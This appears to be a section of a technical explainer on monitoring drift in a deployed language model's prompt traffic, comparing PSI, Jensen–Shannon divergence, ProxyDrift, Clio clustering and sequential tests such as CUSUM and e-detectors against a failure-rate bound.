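Σ q · ln(q/p) + Σ p · ln(p/q) = Σ (q − p) · ln(q/p)

so PSI is their sum, and swapping the old and new samples leaves it unchanged. Statisticians also call it the Jeffreys divergence.

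*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the PSI's name and customary thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis. Banks use statistical models to predict which borrowers will default, and they check that current borrowers resemble those the model was built on. Lewis recommended no action for a PSI below 0.1, further investigation between 0.1 and 0.25, and possibly rebuilding the model above 0.25. Other fields have since adopted the thresholds, sometimes with changes. *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of data-quality measures for medical AI, counts a PSI above 0.2 as a significant change.

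Yurdakul (2018) points out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that people use these thresholds without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes. Both rates depend heavily on the sample sizes and the number of categories.

### How large PSI is without drift

Suppose the reference sample has n prompts and the current sample has m. Even if nothing has changed, the measured shares will differ by chance. For small differences, ln(q/p) is close to (q − p)/p, so PSI is close to Σ (q − p)²/p.

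For a category with true share s, the difference q − p has a variance of s(1 − s)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by s leaves (1 − s)(1/n + 1/m). The true shares add up to 1, so the sum over K categories is

expected PSI ≈ (K − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, credit Yurdakul and Naranjo with the full result: without drift, PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, scaled by (1/n + 1/m). Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked this with 10,000 simulations, using ten categories and 500 observations per sample. The average PSI was 0.0183, compared with a predicted 0.0180.

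With 500 clusters and 5,000 prompts in each sample, the expected PSI is 499 × 0.0004, or 0.20, with a standard deviation of about 0.013. Even if traffic never changed, nearly every such comparison would call for an investigation under Lewis's thresholds, and at least half would count as significant under the 0.2 threshold.

With few categories and many prompts, the same thresholds are far too lax. With three categories, 30,000 reference prompts and 10,000 current ones, PSI averages about 0.0003 when there is no drift and stays below 0.0008 in 95% of samples. A PSI of 0.05 would therefore be overwhelming evidence of drift, but by convention it requires no action.

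Potgieter and colleagues found both problems in simulations. With ten equal categories and only 50 borrowers, PSI exceeded 0.25 in 24% of samples drawn without drift. With 500 borrowers and a true PSI of 0.1, it exceeded 0.25 in only 0.03% of samples. They count the second result as a failure to detect a moderate change, although an accurate estimate would be close to 0.1 and therefore below 0.25. The underlying problem is that nobody has linked the 0.25 threshold to a particular amount of harm.

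A developer can calculate a better threshold from the chi-square distribution or by simulation. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde et al., 2023) describes the simulation. The developer draws m random prompts from the reference shares, calculates PSI, repeats this many times, and takes the value that 95% of the results fall below. This assumes that the reference shares are exact. If they come from a sample, the developer should simulate that sample each time as well.

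The right threshold prevents excess false alarms, but small changes are still hard to detect when there are many categories. With 500 clusters, 30,000 reference prompts and 10,000 current ones, the 95% threshold is 0.074 and the average PSI without drift is 0.067. Change 1 adds only 0.007, so the test would detect it about half the time, even if group C's clusters contained no other prompts. With the same prompts and three categories, the test would almost certainly detect it.

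### Empty categories

If a category is empty in one sample but not the other, PSI is infinite. In one of du Pisanie and colleagues' simulated examples, this happened because a few borrowers had very large balances and nobody in the original sample did.

A common remedy is to add a small amount to every share. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* proposes doing this inside the logarithm by spreading one extra observation evenly over all the categories. It also advises against using the same threshold for every application.

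The PSI depends on how much the developer adds. Suppose 50 of 10,000 current prompts (0.5%) belong to a category absent from the 30,000 reference prompts, and there are three other categories. Spreading one extra observation over the categories gives a PSI of 0.033, while adding half a prompt to each category in both samples gives 0.029. Both values are well below 0.1, so by convention no action is needed. Yet by the worst-case reasoning used earlier, these untested prompts could raise the failure rate to fifty times the bound. A separate alarm should therefore go off when an empty category starts to fill, whatever the PSI.

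Nearly empty categories also cause problems. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend an expected count of at least five in every category of both samples, or ten to be safer. If counts are lower, the developer should merge categories or use a permutation test. Merging a small but dangerous category is risky, so the developer should preferably merge small categories with similar failure rates and collect more prompts for the rest.

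### Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each set of shares with the average of the two, so it stays finite when a category is empty. It cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that this bound prevents one small category from dominating the total but also makes the measure less sensitive.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu show that, for small changes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about one-eighth of PSI, so the two measures carry nearly the same information. In their simulations of a real change, sample size affected detection much more than the choice of measure did. With 200 observations per sample, a test using PSI detected the change 32% of the time, and one using the divergence detected it 27% of the time. With 1,000, both detected it about 96% of the time.

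The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence. Levit and colleagues divide the divergence by ln 2 first, which gives a distance between 0 and 1.

### What these measures show in the running example

Change 1 moves one point of traffic from everyday writing to group C, and change 2 moves thirty points from everyday writing to coding.

| | Change 1 (harmful) | Change 2 (benign) |
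|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.007 | 0.38 |
| Customary reading of PSI | no action | major change |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0009 | 0.047 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.035 | 0.26 |
| True failure rate | 0.000113 | 0.000066 |

The usual thresholds miss change 1 and raise a false alarm at change 2. A lower threshold would catch change 1 but would still raise the false alarm, because PSI depends only on the topic shares. PSI would be the same if coding and self-harm swapped failure rates.

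Du Pisanie and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated loan applicants, whose default rate was 9.92% in the original sample. Changing two characteristics in ways that offset each other raised PSI for one of them to 0.20 but lowered the default rate only to 9.69%. Smaller changes to six characteristics left every finite PSI below 0.03 but raised the default rate to 10.67%. They conclude that none of the measures they reviewed, including several alternatives to PSI, shows how a change affects the overall outcome.

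### Weighting shares by failure rate

The group-wise alarm rule described earlier gives the right answer from the same shares. Each possible increase in the table is a group's gain in share multiplied by the upper limit on its failure rate, and the total must not exceed the headroom of 0.00005. These upper limits come from the release test and the extra tests of groups B and C.

| Group | Upper limit on failure rate | Change 1: change in share | Change 1: possible increase | Change 2: change in share | Change 2: possible increase |
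|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyday writing | 0.00014 | −1 point | 0 | −30 points | 0 |
| B: coding | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | +30 points | 0.00003 |
| C: medication and self-harm | 0.0063 | +1 point | 0.000063 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **0.000063** | | **0.00003** |

Change 1 exceeds the headroom and change 2 does not. The increases would be 0.00005 for change 1 and 0.000003 for change 2 if we used the true failure rates and counted the groups that shrank.

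Sampling error has little effect on the total. With 10,000 current prompts, the measured change in group C's share has a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points when nothing has changed, and only a rise of at least 0.8 points would set off the alarm. After change 1, the total would exceed the headroom in about nine samples out of ten. The uncertainty in the failure-rate limits is a bigger problem, and reducing it requires graded responses.

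User ratings are a poor substitute for those grades. Morandi and Viswanathan also weight each topic's quality by its share of traffic, but they estimate quality from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In their simulation, dissatisfied users were more likely to leave a rating, and the plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it required knowing roughly how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings. Even a 4-point error is far too large for checking a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

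Potgieter and colleagues suggest a different improvement on PSI, which is to test whether any category's share has moved by more than a tolerance, δ. They show that if no share has, the overall default rate can change by at most δ times the sum of the categories' default rates. For the failure-rate limits in the table, δ would have to be about 0.76 percentage points to keep the change within the headroom.

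This rule would catch change 1, but it would also flag change 2, because a single tolerance has to be strict enough for the most dangerous group. Their recommended δ is also a poor fit for a failure-rate bound because it is proportional to sampling error, so a larger sample makes the test stricter even if the risk is the same.

### Microsoft's ProxyDrift

ProxyDrift, the system that Levit and colleagues built, runs in office software with hundreds of millions of users.

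After each session, a language model labels the interaction inside the restricted production system. The labels cover 21 dimensions. The model judges 17 of them, including the type of request, the subject, the tone and the kind of output the user wants, and gives each label a confidence score. Ordinary software measures the other four, which are the number of characters and words, the language and the file types. If the model's answer breaks the required format, the software returns a list of errors and the model tries again, up to ten attempts.

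Only the labels leave the production system. Scheduled programs count them daily to get the shares for each dimension and the number of times each pair of labels occurs together.

To compare a test set with traffic, the team calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance for each dimension. They chose this measure because it increases sharply when a category that is common in traffic is missing from the test set. They then convert the distance to the alignment score mentioned earlier:

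alignment = 1 − (measured distance) / (average distance after shuffling)

To compute the average, they shuffle the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times while keeping the traffic's shares fixed. If the result is negative, they set it to zero.

Unlike the permutation test for embeddings, this shuffling does not show how large a distance can arise by chance, so an alignment of 0.95 could reflect either real drift or just a small sample.

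The overall score is a weighted average across dimensions. Experts weight each dimension by its importance. The team then reduces the weight of any dimension that mostly repeats information from others, because otherwise one change, counted several times, could dominate the score. For instance, if the number of characters provides 90% of the information in the number of words, the weight for the number of words falls by 0.8 × 90%, or 72%.

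The hand-written test set with the poor overall score scored below 0.40 on most individual dimensions. For the synthetic set that scored 0.917, the team accounted for which labels tend to occur together. They drew each label independently, based on its share of traffic, for a second synthetic set, which scored 0.897.

The small gap between the synthetic sets points to a weakness in the score, which compares only one dimension at a time. A test set can score well even if its combinations of labels are unrealistic. For example, the share of urgent health prompts could double without changing the overall share of urgent prompts or health prompts, if other combinations became rarer. ProxyDrift already counts pairs of labels, so a developer could monitor the riskiest pairs directly.

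The score also shares PSI's problem with small, dangerous groups. For the three groups in the running example, the alignment between the reference shares and current traffic is 0.93 after change 1 and 0.49 after change 2. Levit and colleagues call anything above two-thirds good, so change 1, the harmful one, would pass. Importance weights do not solve this because they apply to a whole dimension, such as subject, not to single labels within it. The published scheme has a label for medicine and health but none for self-harm.

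Levit and colleagues looked for labels that predict bad results, using 5,293 interactions that users had rated. Seven dimensions, including sentiment, type of request and subject, gave a consistent signal. Of the queries labelled as frustrated, 93% received a thumbs-down. It is unclear how unusual that is, because the paper gives the share of positive ratings in this dataset as 70.5% in one place and 27% in another.

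In a second study, they examined 2,346 rated questions about Excel files. Users were somewhat more dissatisfied when a question depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell styling, although none of these differences was statistically significant on its own. They found that the assistant was discarding some of this information to save space. After they restored it, 8 of 20 previously unsatisfactory responses became satisfactory.

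These results support using labels to improve a test set and find weak points. They do not show how reliably ProxyDrift detects drift over time, because the alignment results compare test sets with a single week of traffic. The daily shares are more useful than the alignment score for monitoring a failure-rate bound, because the developer can multiply the shares by failure-rate limits.

### Clustering private chats

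*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to study conversations without having people read them. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system embeds the summaries, groups them with k-means, and has a model name the clusters and arrange them in a hierarchy. On 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio recovered the correct broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

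Analysts can colour the clusters by growth rate or by safety-classifier score. A fast-growing cluster with high scores is an obvious candidate for new tests. But to track shares over time, a developer would have to keep the clusters from one run fixed.

To protect privacy, Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, which can hide small groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from the output of such a system, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. In the example where self-harm conversations make up a fifth of group C, they account for 0.2% of traffic, or 20 conversations in a sample of 10,000. With a minimum of 50, they would be missing from the results even if they doubled to 40. The developer could use a larger sample, or decide in advance to count self-harm conversations under a fixed label and report only the total.

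Privacy rules also limit whose conversations the developer can count. The published Clio results exclude business and API customers, including those whose contracts prevent Anthropic from retaining their data. Consumer chats cannot be used to estimate topic shares for these customers, whose traffic may contain far more coding and far fewer personal questions. If the bound should cover them, the developer needs their permission to label prompts as they arrive and keep only the counts.

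## Testing for change continuously

Prompts arrive continuously, so a developer needs a monitor that can raise an alarm on any day. The permutation test and the classifier test each compare two samples of fixed size, and their 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single comparison. Statisticians use sequential tests for data that keep arriving. These tests update a running total with each observation and raise an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

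### Repeating a weekly test

If a developer tests for drift every week at the 5% level, on independent data, each week without drift has a 95% chance of producing no false alarm. In a year without drift, the chance of no false alarms in 52 weeks is 0.95^52, or about 7%. The developer therefore has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in the year, and should expect two or three. In practice the weekly results are not quite independent, because every test uses the same reference sample. If that sample is unusual, false alarms will come in runs.

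Pooling all the prompts since launch and testing the growing pool each week does not prevent false alarms. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) point out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that repeating a one-off test in this way will, with probability one, eventually detect a change that never happened. The measured difference, in standard errors, keeps fluctuating as data arrive and eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

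A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 52 and raise an alarm only when a week's p-value is below about 0.001. This keeps the chance of a false alarm during the year within 5%, and it works well for large changes. With 10,000 labelled prompts a week, it will detect change 1, the doubling of group C (medication and self-harm), at the end of the first week.

But each weekly test uses only that week's data. If group C's share rose only to 1.2%, the corrected test would detect it in roughly one week out of eight, even though several slightly high counts in a row would be good evidence of a change. A sequential test adds up that evidence and can also raise an alarm mid-week.

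### CUSUM

The best-known sequential test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It starts with S = 0 and updates S after each observation x:

S = max(0, S + ln(Q(x)/P(x)))

The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, explain why this works. Before a change, the log-likelihood ratio is negative on average, so S stays near zero. After the change it is positive on average, so S climbs until it reaches h. Without the floor at zero, S would fall far below zero during a long period without change, and would then take longer to reach h after a change.

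Suppose the developer wants to detect a rise in group C's share from 1% to 2%. A prompt from group C has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.01, or 2, and adds 0.693 to S. Any other prompt has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.99 and subtracts about 0.0102, so one prompt from group C offsets about 68 others. For a batch of 1,000 prompts with k from group C, the total is 0.703k − 10.15.

The table covers seven batches, with h = 7 and S updated once per batch. The share doubles after batch 4. The last column shows the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, R, explained in the next part.

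| Batch | Group C prompts | Added to S | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −4.5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 13 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 16 | +1.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 9 | −3.8 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 19 | +3.2 | 3.2 | 28 |
| 6 | 17 | +1.8 | 5.0 | 173 |
| 7 | 22 | +5.3 | 10.3 | 36,000 |

The alarm goes off at batch 7, 3,000 prompts after the change. A separate 5% test on each batch would have raised a false alarm at batch 3, because a count of 16 or more is significant at that level. In the CUSUM, batch 3 added only 1.1 to S, and batch 4 cancelled that increase.

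The developer has to choose in advance which change to look for. With the settings above, S tends to climb only if group C's share is above about 1.44%, so a lasting rise to 1.4% could go undetected for a very long time. A rise to 3% would set off the alarm sooner than a rise to 2%.

Labelling errors make S rise more slowly. With the imperfect labelling model described earlier, S gains only about 1.9 per thousand prompts after change 1, compared with 3.9 for perfect labels, even if the developer sets up the CUSUM for the measured shares instead of the true ones.

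### The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from the 1960s, uses the same likelihood ratios but multiplies them:

R = (1 + R) · Q(x)/P(x)

R also starts at zero. The 1 allows for the possibility that the change begins with the current observation. R is a sum with one term for each possible starting time of the change, and each term is the likelihood ratio of all the data since that time. CUSUM uses only the largest term, and S is the logarithm of that term, or zero if the logarithm is negative.

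CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts usually behave alike, because after a real change a few starting times account for most of the Shiryaev–Roberts sum. In the table, R passes 1,100 (about e^7) in the same batch that S passes 7. When P and Q are both known, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any procedure with the same rate of false alarms, while Shiryaev–Roberts minimises a form of average delay. This difference hardly matters to a developer who can only guess Q.

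### Two ways to limit false alarms

The usual measure of false alarms for these procedures is the average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. Flynn and Yoo give a lower limit of e^h for CUSUM's average run length. In the example, each observation is a batch, so h = 7 gives an average run length of at least 1,096 batches, or about 1.1 million prompts. At 10,000 prompts a week, that is about two years.

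A false alarm can come much earlier than the average. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) simulated a Shiryaev–Roberts monitor 100,000 times on data that never changed, with a target run length of 1 million observations. The mean time to a false alarm was 1.125 million observations, but the median was 0.78 million, and a quarter of the alarms came before 0.32 million. The standard deviation was about as large as the mean, as it is for events that occur at random at a constant rate. If false alarms follow that pattern, a monitor with an average run length of one year has a 63% chance of raising one within the year.

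The alternative is to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for instance to 1%, however long the monitor runs. Jiang and Bodenham (2026), in *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection*, trace this approach to Chu and colleagues and the run-length approach to Page. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, call the limit on ever raising a false alarm "much more stringent". They note that the delay in detecting a change typically grows with the logarithm of how long the monitor has been running, so the worst average delay has no upper limit.

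A developer who monitors one product for years and can tolerate an occasional unnecessary re-test will usually prefer to control the average run length. Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm makes more sense when responding to each alarm is very expensive, or when a new model will replace the current one within months.

### Conformal test martingales

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts require the probability of each observation under both P and Q. A developer can supply these for a handful of topic shares but not for whole prompts or their embeddings. Vovk and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the rank of each new observation among the earlier ones. For prompts, the steps would be:

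1. Give the new prompt a score, such as its distance from the nearest reference prompt.
2. Calculate the fraction of all scores so far that are lower, breaking ties at random. This fraction is the p-value, p.
3. Multiply the current capital, which starts at 1, by 1 + ε(p − 0.5). The developer sets ε before seeing p, to 1 to bet on high values, −1 to bet on low values, or 0 to sit out.

If nothing has changed, every order of the prompts is equally likely, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The multiplier then averages 1, which makes the capital a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is its current value. By Ville's inequality, raising an alarm when the capital reaches 100 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%.

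This rule has a weakness: the capital shrinks as long as the data don't change. In the researchers' simulations, the median capital after a million unchanged observations was 10^−1720, and the rule would detect a later change only after the capital had recovered from that loss. They therefore apply CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts to the ratio between the current capital and its value at each earlier time, so that old losses don't count.

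A test of the method started with white wines and then switched to red. A score based on the distance to the nearest training example raised an alarm after a median of 29 red wines. Scores based on how badly a model predicted the wines' quality took from about 55 to more than 700 red wines, depending on the model and the error measure. The distance score ignores whether predictions have become worse, so it would also raise an alarm for a harmless change.

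Change 1 replaces only one prompt in a hundred, whereas the switch to red wine replaced every observation. Even if a score picks out group C perfectly, so that the group's prompts always have p-values above 0.99, the average p-value rises only from 0.5 to 0.505 after change 1. A bettor who uses ε = 1 throughout typically loses about 4.4% of the capital per prompt before the change and still loses about 4.0% after it. A better bet would double the capital whenever p is above 0.99 and multiply it by 0.98/0.99 otherwise, which is the likelihood ratio from the CUSUM example. The guarantee against false alarms holds for either bet, but only a bet designed for a small, rare group will detect change 1 quickly.

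Vovk and colleagues also saw the capital stop growing in some runs well after the switch, because the comparison set by then included so many red wines that new ones no longer ranked as unusual. If a monitor of this kind doesn't detect a change early, it may never detect it, and the same is true of a monitor that compares traffic with the previous week's.

One proposal for users who want to plan ahead is a fixed schedule, which a developer could adapt for re-tests. The developer would set a date for the next re-test and bring it forward only on strong evidence of change. Three versions of the monitor run at once, and an alarm requires at least two of them to agree. If each has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, the expected number of false alarms is at most 0.03, so the chance of two or more is at most half that, or 1.5%. The monitor uses one alarm rule suited to early changes and another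 suited to later ones, which brings the limit on the total chance of a false alarm to 3% over a million observations.

### Kernel CUSUM

Flynn and Yoo replace the log-likelihood ratio with an estimate of MMD², the kernel distance between two sets of embeddings. For every two new prompts, x and x′, the monitor draws two reference prompts, y and y′, at random and adds

k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(x′, y) − δ

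to the running sum, which again cannot fall below zero. The first four terms average zero before a change and MMD² after it. Subtracting δ makes the sum tend to fall before the change, and it tends to rise afterwards only if MMD² exceeds δ. In one simulated example, the variance of the data quadrupled after observation 200. Ordinary CUSUM, which knew both distributions, raised an alarm 12 observations later, and the kernel version took 25.

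Small changes are far harder to detect. As with a single MMD test, any δ small enough to catch change 1 would also flag change 2, the harmless move from everyday writing to coding. Because each step uses only four prompts, the upward trend after change 1 would take hundreds of millions of prompts to exceed the random variation. This assumes the lower noise level from earlier and a δ of 0.00001, which is half the MMD² of change 1.

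Comparing whole blocks of prompts is more efficient. *Online Kernel CUSUM for Change-Point Detection* (Wei and Xie, 2022) compares the most recent B prompts with several reference blocks of the same size, for every B from 2 up to a set maximum. It divides each result by the standard deviation that result would have without drift, and uses the largest value as its statistic. A window of fixed length often mixes prompts from before and after the change, which dilutes the difference. Trying every length usually means that one window starts close to the change. In simulations, this statistic rose noticeably faster than one with a fixed window.

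However, w would have to be in the tens of thousands to detect change 1, since an ordinary MMD test needs about 35,000 prompts from each period. The computation for each new prompt grows with the square of w, so it would be very large.

Jiang and Bodenham adjust the memory length automatically by comparing each observation with a weighted average of past data and giving old data less weight when the two differ. This method suits abrupt changes of unknown size. It is riskier for a failure-rate bound because, like a rolling reference, it can miss slow drift.

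### E-detectors

E-detectors, which Shin and colleagues introduced, generalise both CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts. Imagine a gambler who bets that the traffic has changed. Before each prompt arrives, the gambler puts in one new dollar and stakes it along with all earlier winnings. The gambler also chooses a witness function, f, which should give higher values to prompts that have become more common. The return on the bet is f(x) minus the average of f under P, so if nothing has changed the expected return is zero. With M for the gambler's total wealth,

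M = (1 + M)(1 + bet × return)

and the alarm goes off when M reaches 1/a.

The average run length is then at least 1/a. If nothing has changed, every bet is fair, so the gambler's expected wealth at the time of the alarm is no more than the expected number of dollars put in. The gambler puts in one dollar per prompt, so that number is the average run length. The alarm goes off only when the wealth reaches 1/a, so the average run length must be at least 1/a. For an average run length of at least a million prompts, the developer sets the alarm at a million dollars.

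For group C, let f be 1 for prompts in the group and 0 for others, with an average of 0.01 before the change. The return is then 0.99 for a prompt in group C and −0.01 for any other. A bet of about 1.01 multiplies the wealth by 2 for a prompt in the group and by 0.99 for any other. These multipliers equal the likelihood ratios given earlier, so the classical procedure is a special case.

The proof requires only that the bets are never favourable on average while traffic is acceptable, so prompts need not be independent and P need not be fixed. The developer can therefore define "no change" as a range. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They define the team's poor period as an average score difference of −1 or worse and look for a rise above +1. Their only other assumption about the scores is a maximum size. Set to an average run length of at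 least 1,000 games, the monitor detects an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

A developer could likewise define acceptable traffic as any mix in which group C's share, given everything seen so far, stays below 1.5%. Variation between weekdays and weekends would then not count as a change if the share stayed below that limit.

The same idea can link the alarm to risk. Suppose the developer scores each prompt with the upper limit on its group's failure rate from the earlier alarm rule. The average score is 0.00019 at release, 0.00025 after change 1 and 0.00018 after change 2. A gambler who bets that the average exceeds 0.00019 will tend to win after change 1 and lose after change 2, however large change 2 is. Like the alarm rule, this test depends on good failure-rate limits for each group.

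The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector with the same guarantee, so a developer can monitor many groups without raising the threshold for the average. With 20 groups, a single detector has to reach 20 times the threshold to set off the alarm by itself. For group C after change 1, reaching that level takes fewer than 800 additional prompts on average.

### Learning what to look for

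An e-detector allows the gambler to change f at every step, as long as the choice depends only on earlier data. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use this to learn, while the monitor is running, what has changed. At each step, their method estimates when a change might have begun, trains a classifier to separate the observations before that point from those after it, and uses the classifier as f for the next observation.

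They have to estimate the average of f under P from a calibration set of m observations collected before monitoring starts. Their guarantee is therefore asymptotic. The average run length reaches its target as m grows but may fall short for any particular m. In simulations, m = 30 was enough for every target they tried, and the only shortfall came with m = 10 and a target of 10,000.

The researchers compared several monitors. One used embeddings, and another used features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits an embedding into separate, often interpretable parts). A third used yes-or-no questions that a language model proposed about the observations. An ensemble averaged the embedding and question monitors. For comparison, the fixed monitors used conformal martingales with a score chosen in advance.

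| Data | Change | Fastest monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88% | Questions, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then questions |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rose from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then questions |
| Clinical notes | An AI note-taking tool received an update | Ensemble and embeddings |

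For the reviews, the language model soon generated a question about whether a review mentioned the restaurant's ambiance. The question monitor was only slightly slower to detect the change than a monitor given the true direction of the change in advance. A fixed monitor for ambiance was surprisingly slow. Its designers had set its direction by embedding a written description of the change, and that direction apparently matched the real change poorly.

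The clinical notes came from rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco. Each observation recorded how a doctor had edited the AI tool's draft. After the update, drafts were more concise and doctors removed unnecessary material less often. Embeddings worked well here because the whole structure of the notes had changed, but hospital staff found the questions more useful for deciding what to do. The tool's behaviour had changed, so this case does not show how well the method detects input drift.

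All the adaptive monitors were faster than the fixed ones on the reviews and the clinical notes, and the ensemble was first or second in every test. Part of the advantage may come from the betting scheme, since the fixed monitors used a different one.

These changes are also far larger than a move from 1% to 2%. Even for a monitor that knows exactly what to look for, each review after the change provides about 76 times as much evidence as each prompt after change 1. Each test stream of reviews had 300 observations after the change. In 300 prompts after change 1, we would expect six from group C instead of three, which would give a classifier very little to learn from.

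A calibration set of 30 is also too small for a rare group. It would contain no prompts from group C about three times in four. If f marks that group, the monitor would then use an average of 0 instead of 0.01. With the bet of 0.5 that Zhou and colleagues use, every prompt from group C would multiply the wealth by 1.5, and no prompt would reduce it. An alarm set for an average run length of a million prompts would go off after about 2,000.

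The 30,000 prompts from the release test are a much better calibration set because they give group C's share to within about 0.06 percentage points. Even an error of that size can shorten a very long average run length several-fold. Calculating the returns with an upper confidence limit on the share, about 1.1%, is safer but slows detection slightly.

### Monitoring streams of model decisions

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports tests on streams of decisions by two small language models. A CUSUM on the system's own risk estimate detected a complete move to a new subject area in 97% to 99% of streams, and the arrival of new classes in 98% to 100%, usually within about a dozen items. When only the shares of existing classes changed, every signal based on embeddings or on the model's confidence detected the change in at most 1% of streams, because each item still looked normal. Both changes in the running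 example are of this type. A separate test that tracked labels did detect this type of change, which supports counting group C directly.

Several of the detectors also raised false alarms in 6% to 10% of unchanged streams, although their designers had used simulated data to set the thresholds for 5%. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives another reason to test a monitor on unchanged traffic. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs with models that screen text for harmful content, but in 68 it did so before the change began, and in 45 it also raised one on a matching stream with no change. That left 694 detections (87%) with neither problem. A developer can test for false alarms before launch by replaying held-out reference prompts through the monitor.

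### Prompts that depend on one another

Most of these guarantees assume that prompts before a change are independent draws from one distribution. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this assumption does not fit deployed models, because users react to earlier responses, tools feed results back into the conversation, and retrieved documents change over time. Even exchangeability, the weaker assumption that the order of the data carries no information, is hard to justify.

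Xie proposes treating each interaction as a step in a dependent sequence, recording the prompt with its context, the response, and any feedback. The developer calculates a score from each step, such as a measure of safety or reliability, and applies a sequential test to the scores. A change means that the distribution of the next score, given the history, has shifted. Scores based on responses can also reveal changes in behaviour. When an alarm fires, the developer may need to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them for the new conditions. The paper is a short discussion without experiments, so it does not show how well the monitor would work.

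Ignoring dependence can cause many false alarms. Suppose conversations about medication have five messages each and the developer counts every message. Two extra conversations in a batch of 1,000 then add ten prompts to group C's count, which adds 7.0 to the CUSUM, as much as the threshold itself. Taking one prompt per conversation, as recommended for the embedding tests, removes this effect, but it does not help when a news story leads thousands of people to ask about the same drug on the same day.

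Daily cycles are easier to handle. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding observations in shuffled batches, so that the order within a batch carries no information. Shuffling full-week batches removes the difference between weekdays and weekends, but the developer has to wait for the week to end. *Model-Free Change Point Detection for Mixing Processes* (2023) adapts a kernel CUSUM to data in which the dependence between observations fades as they get further apart in time, and compares the stream with a reference set in blocks. An e-detector with a range for acceptable traffic is another option, provided the range covers the share of group C at the busiest time of an ordinary week. The alarm will still go off if a news story pushes the share above the range, as it should, because the failure rate is higher during the surge.

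## Balancing false alarms against detection delay

A short formula relates CUSUM's false-alarm rate to its detection delay. A developer can use it to estimate how many extra failures will reach users before an alarm, and weigh those failures against the cost of a needless re-test.

### The delay formula

After a change from P to Q, the CUSUM total S rises by KL(Q‖P) per prompt on average, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio under Q. A threshold of ln(ARL) guarantees the chosen average run length (ARL), so

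detection delay ≈ ln(ARL) / KL(Q‖P)

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains why dividing ln(ARL) by KL(Q‖P) estimates the detection delay. Each observation supplies KL(Q‖P) units of evidence on average, and the alarm needs ln(ARL) units.

CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay, where the worst case covers both the moment of the change and the data before it. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proved this in the limit of very long run lengths, and Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved it for any run length. Both results assume independent observations and known distributions P and Q.

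Suppose the developer in the running example wants at most one false alarm per 10 million classified prompts on average. The threshold is ln(10,000,000), or 16.1. For change 1, in which group C (medication and self-harm) grows from 1% to 2% of traffic, each classified prompt supplies

0.02 · ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039

units of evidence, so the delay is about 4,100 prompts.

Making false alarms rarer adds little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length between them. Making them ten times as rare adds ln(10), or 2.3, to the threshold, which delays detection by about 590 prompts. The size of the change affects the delay far more. For a small rise δ in a share p, the divergence is roughly δ²/(2p(1 − p)), so halving the rise makes the delay about four times as long.

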